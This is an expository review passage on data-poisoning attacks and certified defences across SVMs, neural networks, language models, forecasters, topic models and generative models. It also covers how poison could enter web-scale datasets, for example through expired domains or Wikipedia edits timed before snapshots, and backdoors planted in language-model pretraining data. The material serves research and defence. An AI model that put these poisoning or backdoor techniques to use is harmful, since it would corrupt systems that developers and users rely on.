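In most tests of limited knowledge, the attacker doesn't know the model but has similar data and knows the features. Demontis and colleagues' black-box attacker also knows the features, although hiding them protected the malware detector best. With images there is little to hide, because the features are usually the pixels. Security companies often keep some features secret, so black-box success rates on images may greatly overstate the danger to their systems.

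## How much damage is possible, and do defences hold?

For some learning algorithms, researchers can prove a limit on how much harm poisoned data can do, but the proofs usually cover much less poisoned data than published attacks use. Several defences for regression have also failed against attackers who try to avoid detection. Some of these defences have proofs, but the proofs rest on assumptions that such attackers can violate.

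A successful attack gives a lower bound on the possible damage, since a better attack might do more. A certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. If the best known attack raises a filter's error to 10% and a certificate rules out anything above 25%, the worst case lies between those two figures. A wide gap can mean that attackers haven't found the best attack or that the certificate's bound is too loose.

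### Removing outliers before training

Data sanitisation means discarding suspicious items before training. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the damage an attacker can still do after this filtering. The defender discards points that are too far from their class centre, measured both in a straight line and along the direction that joins the two class centres, and then trains an SVM on the rest. The attacker knows the data and the defence, and adds $\varepsilon$ poison points per clean point anywhere in the region $F$ that the filter lets through.

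For any parameters $\theta$, the trained model's average loss on the clean data is at most

$$\frac1n L(D;\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(x,y;\theta),$$

where $L$ is the total loss on the $n$ clean points and $\ell$ is the loss on a single point. Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the trained model can't fit the poisoned data worse than $\theta$ does, and no permitted point costs $\theta$ more than the worst one. To find a tight limit, the algorithm alternates between finding the point that the current model handles worst and adjusting the model to it. The points it finds along the way also form an attack, so one calculation gives both bounds.

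In the least-squares example from the first section, suppose that neither coordinate of the poison point may exceed 2 in absolute value. At a slope of $1/9$, the mean squared error on the clean points is 1.98, and the worst permitted point, $(2,-2)$, has a squared error of 4.94. With one poison point for two clean ones, the limit is $1.98 + \tfrac12 \times 4.94 \approx 4.44$, while the true worst case is 1.98. The limit is loose because it includes the poison point's own error, which isn't damage to the clean data.

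The limit is approximate for real test error because it assumes that training and test loss are close and that the filter removes no important clean data.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres. They added up to 30% poison to 13,007 images of 1s and 7s, and to the 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish that Koh and Liang had used. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%, and the certified limits on the error were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same kind of filter.

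The digit data were hard to poison because the two classes are far apart, so a point that passes the filter can't be far on the wrong side. The review data were easier to poison because the centres of the positive and negative reviews are close together. The reviews also have 89,527 word features, and the many irrelevant ones enlarge the region the filter permits without moving the classes apart. The gap between the upper and lower bounds was also wider for text, since the upper bound allows fractional word counts, which a real attack can't use.

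A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may include poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift these estimates far enough to raise the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and to 22% on the dogs and fish. Both data sets remained safe with 5% poison or less. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the bounds to test a defence at the design stage, because computing them requires clean data. The proof also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks.

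### Why some data sets resist

Some data sets resist the best attacks known, even without any defence. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on linear models, using 3% poison. The table shows the strongest result against a linear SVM. Errors are in per cent and increases in percentage points.

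| Data set | Clean error | Increase | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 against 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits, 6 against 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits, 4 against 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

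Separation is the distance between the two class averages along the direction the clean model uses to tell the classes apart. Spread is the standard deviation within the classes along that direction, and permitted width is the range over which the attacker may place points. These matter in the formula above because well-separated classes with little spread keep the clean loss low, and a narrow permitted region limits the loss on the worst poison point.

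Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack exactly for an idealised case, two normal distributions on a line, and found that it depends on the same three properties. For the real data sets, they show only a correlation, and someone could still find a stronger attack. Neither ratio alone is enough to predict how easily a data set can be poisoned. The dogs and fish have a higher separation relative to spread than the 4s and 9s, but were slightly easier to poison.

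A model's accuracy without poisoning is a poor guide to its vulnerability. Removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary cut the error without poisoning to 0.2%, but poisoning then raised it by 33.1 percentage points. On the full Enron data, a filter like the one above lowered the error under poisoning only from 34.8% to 28.8%.

The first attack on SVMs also looks less alarming next to the result for 1s and 7s. With the full training set, about 390 poison points raised the error by 2.4 percentage points, whereas a single poison point in a training set of 100 images had raised it to between 15% and 20%.

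### Voting among separately trained models

For neural networks, the main certificates come from changing how the developer trains and uses the model. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into separate parts, train one network on each, and combine the networks' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part based only on the item's content, so adding or removing one item affects only one network. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned item gives the attacker complete control of that network's vote.

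Suppose 50 networks classify a photograph, and 34 vote for "bird", 12 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". Each network the attacker controls can switch from "bird" to "dog", which cuts the lead of 22 by two. After 11 switches the vote is tied at 23 each. If ties go to "bird", no 11 additions or removals can change the answer. In general, if the top two classes have $n_1$ and $n_2$ votes and the leader wins ties, the certificate is

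$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

Altering an image counts as two changes, because it removes one image and adds another, possibly in a different part. The certificate of 11 changes therefore covers only five altered images.

On CIFAR-10, 50 networks trained on about 1,000 images each reached 70.16% accuracy by voting, compared with 56.39% for an average single member. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and no set of nine changes to the training set could alter it, which gives a median certificate of nine. Using 250 networks raises the largest possible certificate from 25 to 125, but each network sees only about 200 images. Accuracy fell to 55.65%, and the median certificate fell to five. MNIST is much easier to learn from small samples, and 3,000 networks trained on about 20 images each reached 93.36% accuracy and a median certificate of 509 changes, or 0.85%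 of the training set.

The targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 described earlier used 500 poison images, more than 50 times what the median certificate covers. But those attacks were against single networks, and the certificate applies only to the vote. A developer who wants the guarantee has to give up a lot of accuracy, since an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95% on clean CIFAR-10.

The defence loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. Every network can then learn from all the images, and needs its own part of the data set only for the labels. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and at least half the test images were guaranteed to be classified correctly with up to 392 false labels. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that the guarantee for general poisoning also covers backdoors,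 as long as the trigger doesn't fool networks trained on clean data.

Better voting schemes may not raise these numbers much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean items to classify an input correctly, no learner trained on $N$ items can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poison items. If recognising the bird takes 1,000 clean images, the limit is about 50 poison images in a training set of 50,000, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, voting is close to optimal, and larger certificates must come from learners that need less data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines voting by giving each piece of data to several overlapping groups. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) measures the attacker's budget by when the poison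 arrives instead of how much there is, so its guarantees can hold even for unlimited amounts.

### Exact answers for very small models

Other researchers try to certify ordinary training without changing it. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates a region that must contain the trained parameters whatever the attacker does within the budget. This region is an overestimate, and the excess can build up over many training steps until the guarantee is useless.

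*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this excess by writing the poison, every training step and the test predictions as a single optimisation problem. Yes-or-no variables record which items the attacker changes. The best attack the solver has found so far gives a lower bound on the damage, and its relaxations of the problem give an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the worst case is known exactly.

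The formulation covers neural networks, but all the tests used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training points. In a classification task with 100 points, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels within an hour, and for six or more it still gave a valid limit on the damage. In a regression task with 320 points, it found the optimal attack when 50 labels could each change by a limited amount. Each result holds only for one random starting point and one order of the data. The method was still an advance at this scale, because the older approach could guarantee only 0% accuracy on the same problems.

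### Poison that looks ordinary

Many defences for regression look for points with unusually large errors or gradients. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested what happens when the attacker accepts less damage per point in return for poison that resembles clean data. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. They tested three defences on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use:

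- TRIM repeatedly fits a model and keeps the points with the smallest errors.
- Huber regression gives less weight to large errors.
- SEVER removes points with unusual gradients.

None of the defences protected reliably against the stealthy attacks. Huber regression and SEVER come with proofs of robustness, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write that the assumptions behind such proofs usually fail when attackers try to avoid detection. When the attacker put most weight on avoiding detection, most of the defences left the model less accurate than no defence. TRIM, for example, has to discard a set number of points, so if the poison fits the model well, it discards genuine data instead. Even against poison designed purely for damage, some defences helped only when the poison made up less than about 15% of the data, and made the model worse above that. Neural networks showed much the same pattern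 as linear regression.

Stealthier poison did less damage to undefended models, so a filter may still help by forcing attackers to use weaker poison. The experiments include attackers who control a large share of the data, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider realistic when many sensors share the same flaw. They propose a defence called BayesClean, which assesses each data point by the uncertainty of a Bayesian model's prediction there. They report that it improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and uses a lot of poison.

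*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) defends SVMs by repeatedly flipping the labels of some of the most influential points during training, so that the model learns to depend less on any one of them. The method kept higher accuracy than the alternatives as the number of false labels grew. The paper's theorem gives conditions under which training converges, but no bound on the damage an attack can do, so a new attack could still defeat the method.

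### Language models, forecasters and topic models

Voting is harder to apply to a language model because each token depends on the ones before it. If the attacker can change the first token, a certificate for the second is of little use. A certificate for a whole answer is therefore only as strong as the one for its weakest token. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) also certifies a less demanding property, that the model won't produce a particular harmful answer. In the photograph example, the attacker needs to control 12 networks to change the answer at all, but 16 to change it to "cat".

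Researchers fine-tuned 500 copies of a billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples of choosing the right software tool for a request, and had the copies vote on each test request. For the median request, an attacker would need at least 249 poisoned examples out of 50,000 to switch the vote to another valid tool. This guaranteed minimum, called a certificate, is almost the highest possible. However, the vote picked the right tool only 67% of the time, and a certificate can protect a wrong answer as well as a right one. Running all the copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

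Certifying every token gave much weaker results. With 20 copies of the model trained on preference data, a standard vote guaranteed about the first six tokens against one poisoned example, and on average half a token or less against nine. The vote did far better in practice than the guarantee. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, a published attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% of the time against the vote.

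All the copies start from the same pretrained model, so these certificates assume that the pretraining data are clean. They don't cover backdoors like those Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining text, which survived later training on clean data. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would mean pretraining many models, each on separate text, which would be extremely expensive.

For linear autoregressive forecasters, there are guarantees about the learned coefficients instead of individual forecasts. Bhatia, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient and Consistent Robust Time Series Analysis*, estimate which values are false while fitting the model. Their estimate approaches the true coefficients as the series grows, provided that the share of false values stays below the order of $1/(d\log n)$, for a model of order $d$ and a series of $n$ values. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*,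 study several linked series at once. With $m$ series, $k$ nonzero coefficients and $s$ corrupted time steps out of $T$, their error is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{ms}{T}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Collecting more data shrinks the first term, but not the second if the corrupted share stays the same.

This proof allows any values at the corrupted times, but it assumes that the attacker chooses those times without seeing the data. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi note that the 2016 proof seems to need a similar assumption. BackTime's attacker violates this assumption by choosing the times at which a model's predictions are worst. *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) allows arbitrary corruption of a fraction $\eta$ of the data, which adds an error of order $\sqrt\eta$, but it needs many separate recordings of the system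 instead of one long series.

There appears to be no certificate for a neural forecaster trained on poisoned data. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) provides certificates for neural forecasters, but only against changes to a trained model's inputs.

There also seems to be no poisoning certificate for LDA or other topic models, although relevant results may exist in robust statistics. The closest guarantee is in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (2012), whose algorithm provably recovers the topics from enough documents. The guarantee assumes that the topic model generated those documents, which is no longer true once an attacker has edited them.

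## Which learners, data and attackers have been left out?

Few studies examine poisoning attacks on topic models, linear forecasters or learners that train on a continuous stream of data. Dozens of papers now cover text, which looks just as neglected in older surveys. There is also little evidence on how attackers would get poisoned examples into the data that developers actually collect.

### What the surveys counted

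No survey covers the whole field, so a topic missing from a survey may be unstudied or may only be outside that survey's scope. Cinà and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers, but their detailed tables cover only computer vision, with about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences. For other areas they only cite examples: 12 works on reinforcement learning, 11 on federated learning, 6 on regression, and 5 each on clustering, text and graphs.

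These numbers make text look like a minor topic. Three years later, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found 65 papers on language models alone. Their count is generous, because it includes attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data. Of the 65 papers, 39 deal with hiding the poison or the backdoor, 35 with surviving defences and 28 with using less poison, but only 15 with clean-label attacks. (A paper can count under several themes.)

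The main table of *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* lists the attacker's knowledge for 11 attacks. Ten include a white-box setting, five have only that setting, and none is purely black-box. The table is limited evidence that most research assumes an all-knowing attacker, because the sample is small and some of the labels are doubtful. It classes an attack on the SpamBayes filter as white-box, although filling spam with ordinary words requires little more than knowing the victim's language. It also gives that label to a regression attack that appears to come from *Manipulating Machine Learning*, a paper that includes a black-box version as well. The table leaves out the backdoor on face recognition by Chen and colleagues, whose attacker knows neither the model nor the data.

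The survey's definitions also skew the count. It argues that a purely black-box poisoning attack can hardly exist under its strict definition of "black-box", because a poisoning attacker must have some access to the model or the data. But an attacker may be able to add to a data set without being able to read it, for example by publishing a web page that ends up in the training set.

Search terms can also create gaps. The same survey dates the start of related work to between 2014 and 2016, when its keywords first appeared together in titles and abstracts, but its table includes the 2012 attack on support vector machines. Early authors often used other terms, such as Mei and Zhu's "training-set attacks".

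Zhao and colleagues cover only deep learning, so they leave out support vector machines, LDA and linear forecasters. They compare 12 earlier surveys, all of which cover both traditional and deep learning. Seven of the 12 classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge, and none covers language models.

An attack on a topic model such as LDA could easily fall outside the scope of all four surveys, because LDA is unsupervised, isn't a deep network or a large language model, and doesn't process images. The absence of such attacks from the surveys is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the research.

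### Coverage by learner

The table sets out the usual conditions for each kind of learner. The fifth column gives one of the largest published tests.

| Learner | Usual attacker knowledge | Data | Usual goal | Large test | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machines | Learner and training data | Continuous features, labels | More errors overall | Malware detector with 545,333 features | Yes, with filtered data |
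| Topic models (LDA) | Learner and corpus | Word counts | Move a word into or out of a topic | 2,740 speeches | None found |
| Linear forecasters | Learner and training data | Continuous series | Set the coefficients | 100 series of 100 values | Only for error in the coefficients |
| Neural forecasters | Training data, often not the model | Continuous series | Backdoor | Traffic data from hundreds of sensors | None found |
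| Image networks | Anything from nothing to everything | Pixels, labels | More errors, chosen errors or a backdoor | ImageNet, over a million photographs | Yes, by voting, for small budgets |
| Text, recommender and graph models | Some of the data, often not the model | Words, clicks, links | More errors or chosen predictions | About 67,000 training sentences | Some, but loose for text |
| Language models | In pretraining, often nothing about the model | Tokens | Backdoor | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | Only for later training stages |

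The table lists only one training-time attack on topic models, from 2015, and one on linear forecasters, from 2019. There appear to be no later ones, so these seem to be real gaps in the literature. There was also a gap for neural forecasters in 2022, which BackTime and its two successors have since begun to fill, although there is still no certificate.

Support vector machines have been studied often, but mostly on small data sets. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) still used only 8,000 images to train a linear SVM, logistic regression and a random forest. They also showed why testing one kind of attack isn't enough to judge a learner. Random false labels on 20% of the images lowered the random forest's accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 5 to 7 points for the two linear models. But when they added a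 small white square and a false label to 5% of the images, all three models gave the attacker's label to at least 96% of test images with the square.

Defences have been tested just as unevenly. Cinà and colleagues counted around 50 defences tested against small patches used as triggers, but only 11 against triggers that fit naturally into the picture, such as sunglasses. They found none tested against attacks that lower overall accuracy by optimising small changes to correctly labelled images. That gap was already closing in the same year, when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed that adversarial training restores most of the accuracy lost to several kinds of unlearnable data.

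Fendley and colleagues point out that nearly all attacks on language models insert or replace text, and they call poisoning by deletion understudied. They note that developers already remove text they consider harmful or unhelpful, which closely resembles an attack by deletion. An attacker who could influence what developers remove might therefore change a model without adding any text. Deletion has had some attention elsewhere. Zügner and Günnemann's graph attack removes links as well as adding them, and Levine and Feizi's voting certificates cover removed items.

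Some attack goals also fall outside the usual three. Cinà and colleagues mention "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower instead of less accurate. They say they leave privacy out of their overview because they know of no poisoning attack on it. Later in the survey, however, they cite work from 2021 in which poisoning makes a model leak more information about its training data.

### Learning from a stream

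Many systems keep learning after release, as Tay did from its conversations. Someone attacking such a system has to act as the data arrive, and the order of the data matters.

A learner can estimate an average by moving its estimate a fraction of the way towards each new value. If the fraction is always a tenth, the last value has a weight of 0.1 in the final estimate and the value 50 steps earlier has a weight of about 0.0005, so an attacker should poison values near the end. If the fraction is instead $0.25/t$ at step $t$, the first of 400 values has nearly 100 times the weight of the last, so the attacker should poison values at the start.

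Wang and Chaudhuri attacked a linear classifier that takes one gradient step for each item in a data stream. When the attacker cared only about the final model, their attacks concentrated on the end of the stream if the step size stayed constant or fell slowly, and on the start if it fell quickly. When the attacker wanted every intermediate model to perform badly, the start was usually the better target.

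Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker can rewrite a limited number of items in a stream of 400, and chooses the changes by differentiating through the learner's updates. The best online attacks did more damage than flipping labels or placing points from the older SVM attack at random positions in the stream. Learners whose step size fell quickly were the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging many recent models so that no prediction depends heavily on a few items, but they didn't test this.

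That attacker knows the whole stream in advance, which nobody attacking a live system could know. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 work on online poisoning removed this assumption. Their attacker guesses future data from the data seen so far and plans each change with model predictive control, as Chen and Zhu's attacker did against forecasters. In a second version, the attacker trains a neural network in advance to choose each change.

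In one test, the learner was tracking the centres of two clusters, at −1 and 1, and the attacker wanted it to settle on −3 and 3. The attacker's total score combined the size of its changes with the learner's distance from the target, so lower was better. The score was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 for a greedy attacker that considered only the current step, 1,265 for one that planned ahead, and 1,256 for one that could see the future. The planning attacker made large changes early, which raised its score at first, and needed only small ones later.

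The planning attacker also matched the attacker that could see the future in seven of ten tests on real data. In the other three, it could look only 20 steps ahead instead of 80, because Zhang and colleagues limited each attack on 300 items to 24 hours of computing. That limit allows almost five minutes per item, which would be too slow for many live systems. The neural network did better than the planning attacker in those three tests and could respond without making a new plan each time.

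Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what the attacker loses by not knowing how the data are distributed. Let $C$ be the highest possible cost of one step, $\gamma$ the factor that discounts each later step, and $\varepsilon$ the total difference between the true distribution and the attacker's estimate. The extra cost is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma C \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value they used, the limit is $9{,}900\,C\varepsilon$. But the total cost can never exceed $100\,C$, so the limit is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. An attacker would need an enormous sample to estimate a realistic distribution that closely, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

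Not knowing future data therefore seems to hinder the attacker little, at least against simple learners. However, this attacker has other advantages. They know the learner's update rule, see the current model, start with 1,000 clean items in the real-data tests, and may alter every item that arrives. Neither study tested attacks on a neural network. The nearest evidence is PACOL, which attacks networks that learn several tasks in sequence, but its attacker edits whole data sets instead of responding to items as they arrive.

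### Generative models and hidden associations

Most attacks on supervised models aim to cause wrong predictions. A model that generates images has no single correct output, so an attacker may instead want to change how often features appear together. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that does this without changing how often each feature appears overall.

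Take two yes-or-no features, and let $P_{ij}$ be the share of images in which the first has value $i$ and the second has value $j$. The attacker replaces images so that the four shares become

$$P_{00}+\varepsilon, \quad P_{01}-\varepsilon, \quad P_{10}-\varepsilon, \quad P_{11}+\varepsilon.$$

Each feature's overall share stays the same, because every addition cancels a subtraction, but the two features now occur together more often.

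One example uses a collection of celebrity photographs and two features, high cheekbones and being male. The attacker replaces men without high cheekbones with women without them, and women with high cheekbones with men who have them. At full strength, the attack changes the correlation between the features from −0.25 to about 0.9 without changing the share of men or of people with high cheekbones.

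At full strength, the attack replaces 70,170 of the 121,599 training images, or 58%. Replacing fewer images has a proportionally weaker effect. For example, replacing 5% of the data creates a correlation of only 0.1 between two unrelated features that each appear in half of the images. The attacker must also know the data set, though not the model or how the victim trains it.

Mohus and colleagues trained two kinds of image generator, with ten clean and ten poisoned models for each setting. They report that the generated images reproduced the altered associations without a noticeable loss of quality or a change in how often each feature appeared. But comparing ten models with ten others could easily miss a real change in frequency, because the models vary so much. In the example they use to explain their statistical test, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to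 51% across 20 models, compared with about 45% in the training data.

They also argue that a defender couldn't feasibly check every pair of features. This can be feasible for labelled features, since 40 features form only 780 pairs. The harder problem is that the attacker can choose an unlabelled feature, and the defender may have no clean data to compare with.

Mohus and colleagues write that existing backdoor attacks on generative models require control of the training process. This may be true of the image generators they discuss, but Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, which are also generative, by changing only the data. Attacks on unsupervised learning have been studied too, with those on clustering going back to 2008. The remaining gap is in trigger-free attacks that distort what a generator learns about the world. Graf and colleagues have begun to study these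 in language models, using biased claims about companies.

### Getting poison into real data

Cinà and colleagues criticise two common assumptions as unrealistic. The first is that the attacker controls almost the whole training set, which makes success unsurprising. The second is that the attacker knows the exact test image in advance, which is often impossible in practice. They recommend testing attackers who know little, control a small share of the data and face a defender who responds.

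They also cite a survey in which companies named poisoning as their biggest security worry about machine learning, and list several incidents. Besides Tay, a Chinese and a Korean chatbot picked up unwanted statements, and someone showed how to manipulate a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Extremists also tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search.

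These incidents have little in common with the white-box attacks that make up most of the literature. People supplied words, searches or labels to systems that accepted them, and nobody seems to have computed a gradient or needed to see the model. The incidents are poor evidence of how much damage a given amount of poison does, because the accounts include neither a measurement of the poison nor a clean model for comparison. It is also unclear whether the false tags changed a trained model or only the search engine's index.

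Attackers may be able to get the access they need more easily than many researchers once assumed. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could alter widely used web-scale data sets. Publishers often distribute large image collections as lists of web addresses, so someone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. An attacker can also edit a site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, and the snapshot will keep the edit even if moderators soon reverse it. If publishers provided a digital fingerprint of each image, users could detect replaced images, but the check would also reject images that had changed for harmless reasons.

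An attacker with access to a source still has to get the poison into the training set. Developers filter and deduplicate web text, and sometimes rewrite it, before training, but most poisoning experiments begin with the poison already in the training set. Graf and colleagues are an exception. They tested rewriting, which removed one attack but left much of another. For a simple backdoor, 250 documents in the training data may be enough, but it is still unclear how many an attacker would have to publish for 250 to reach it.
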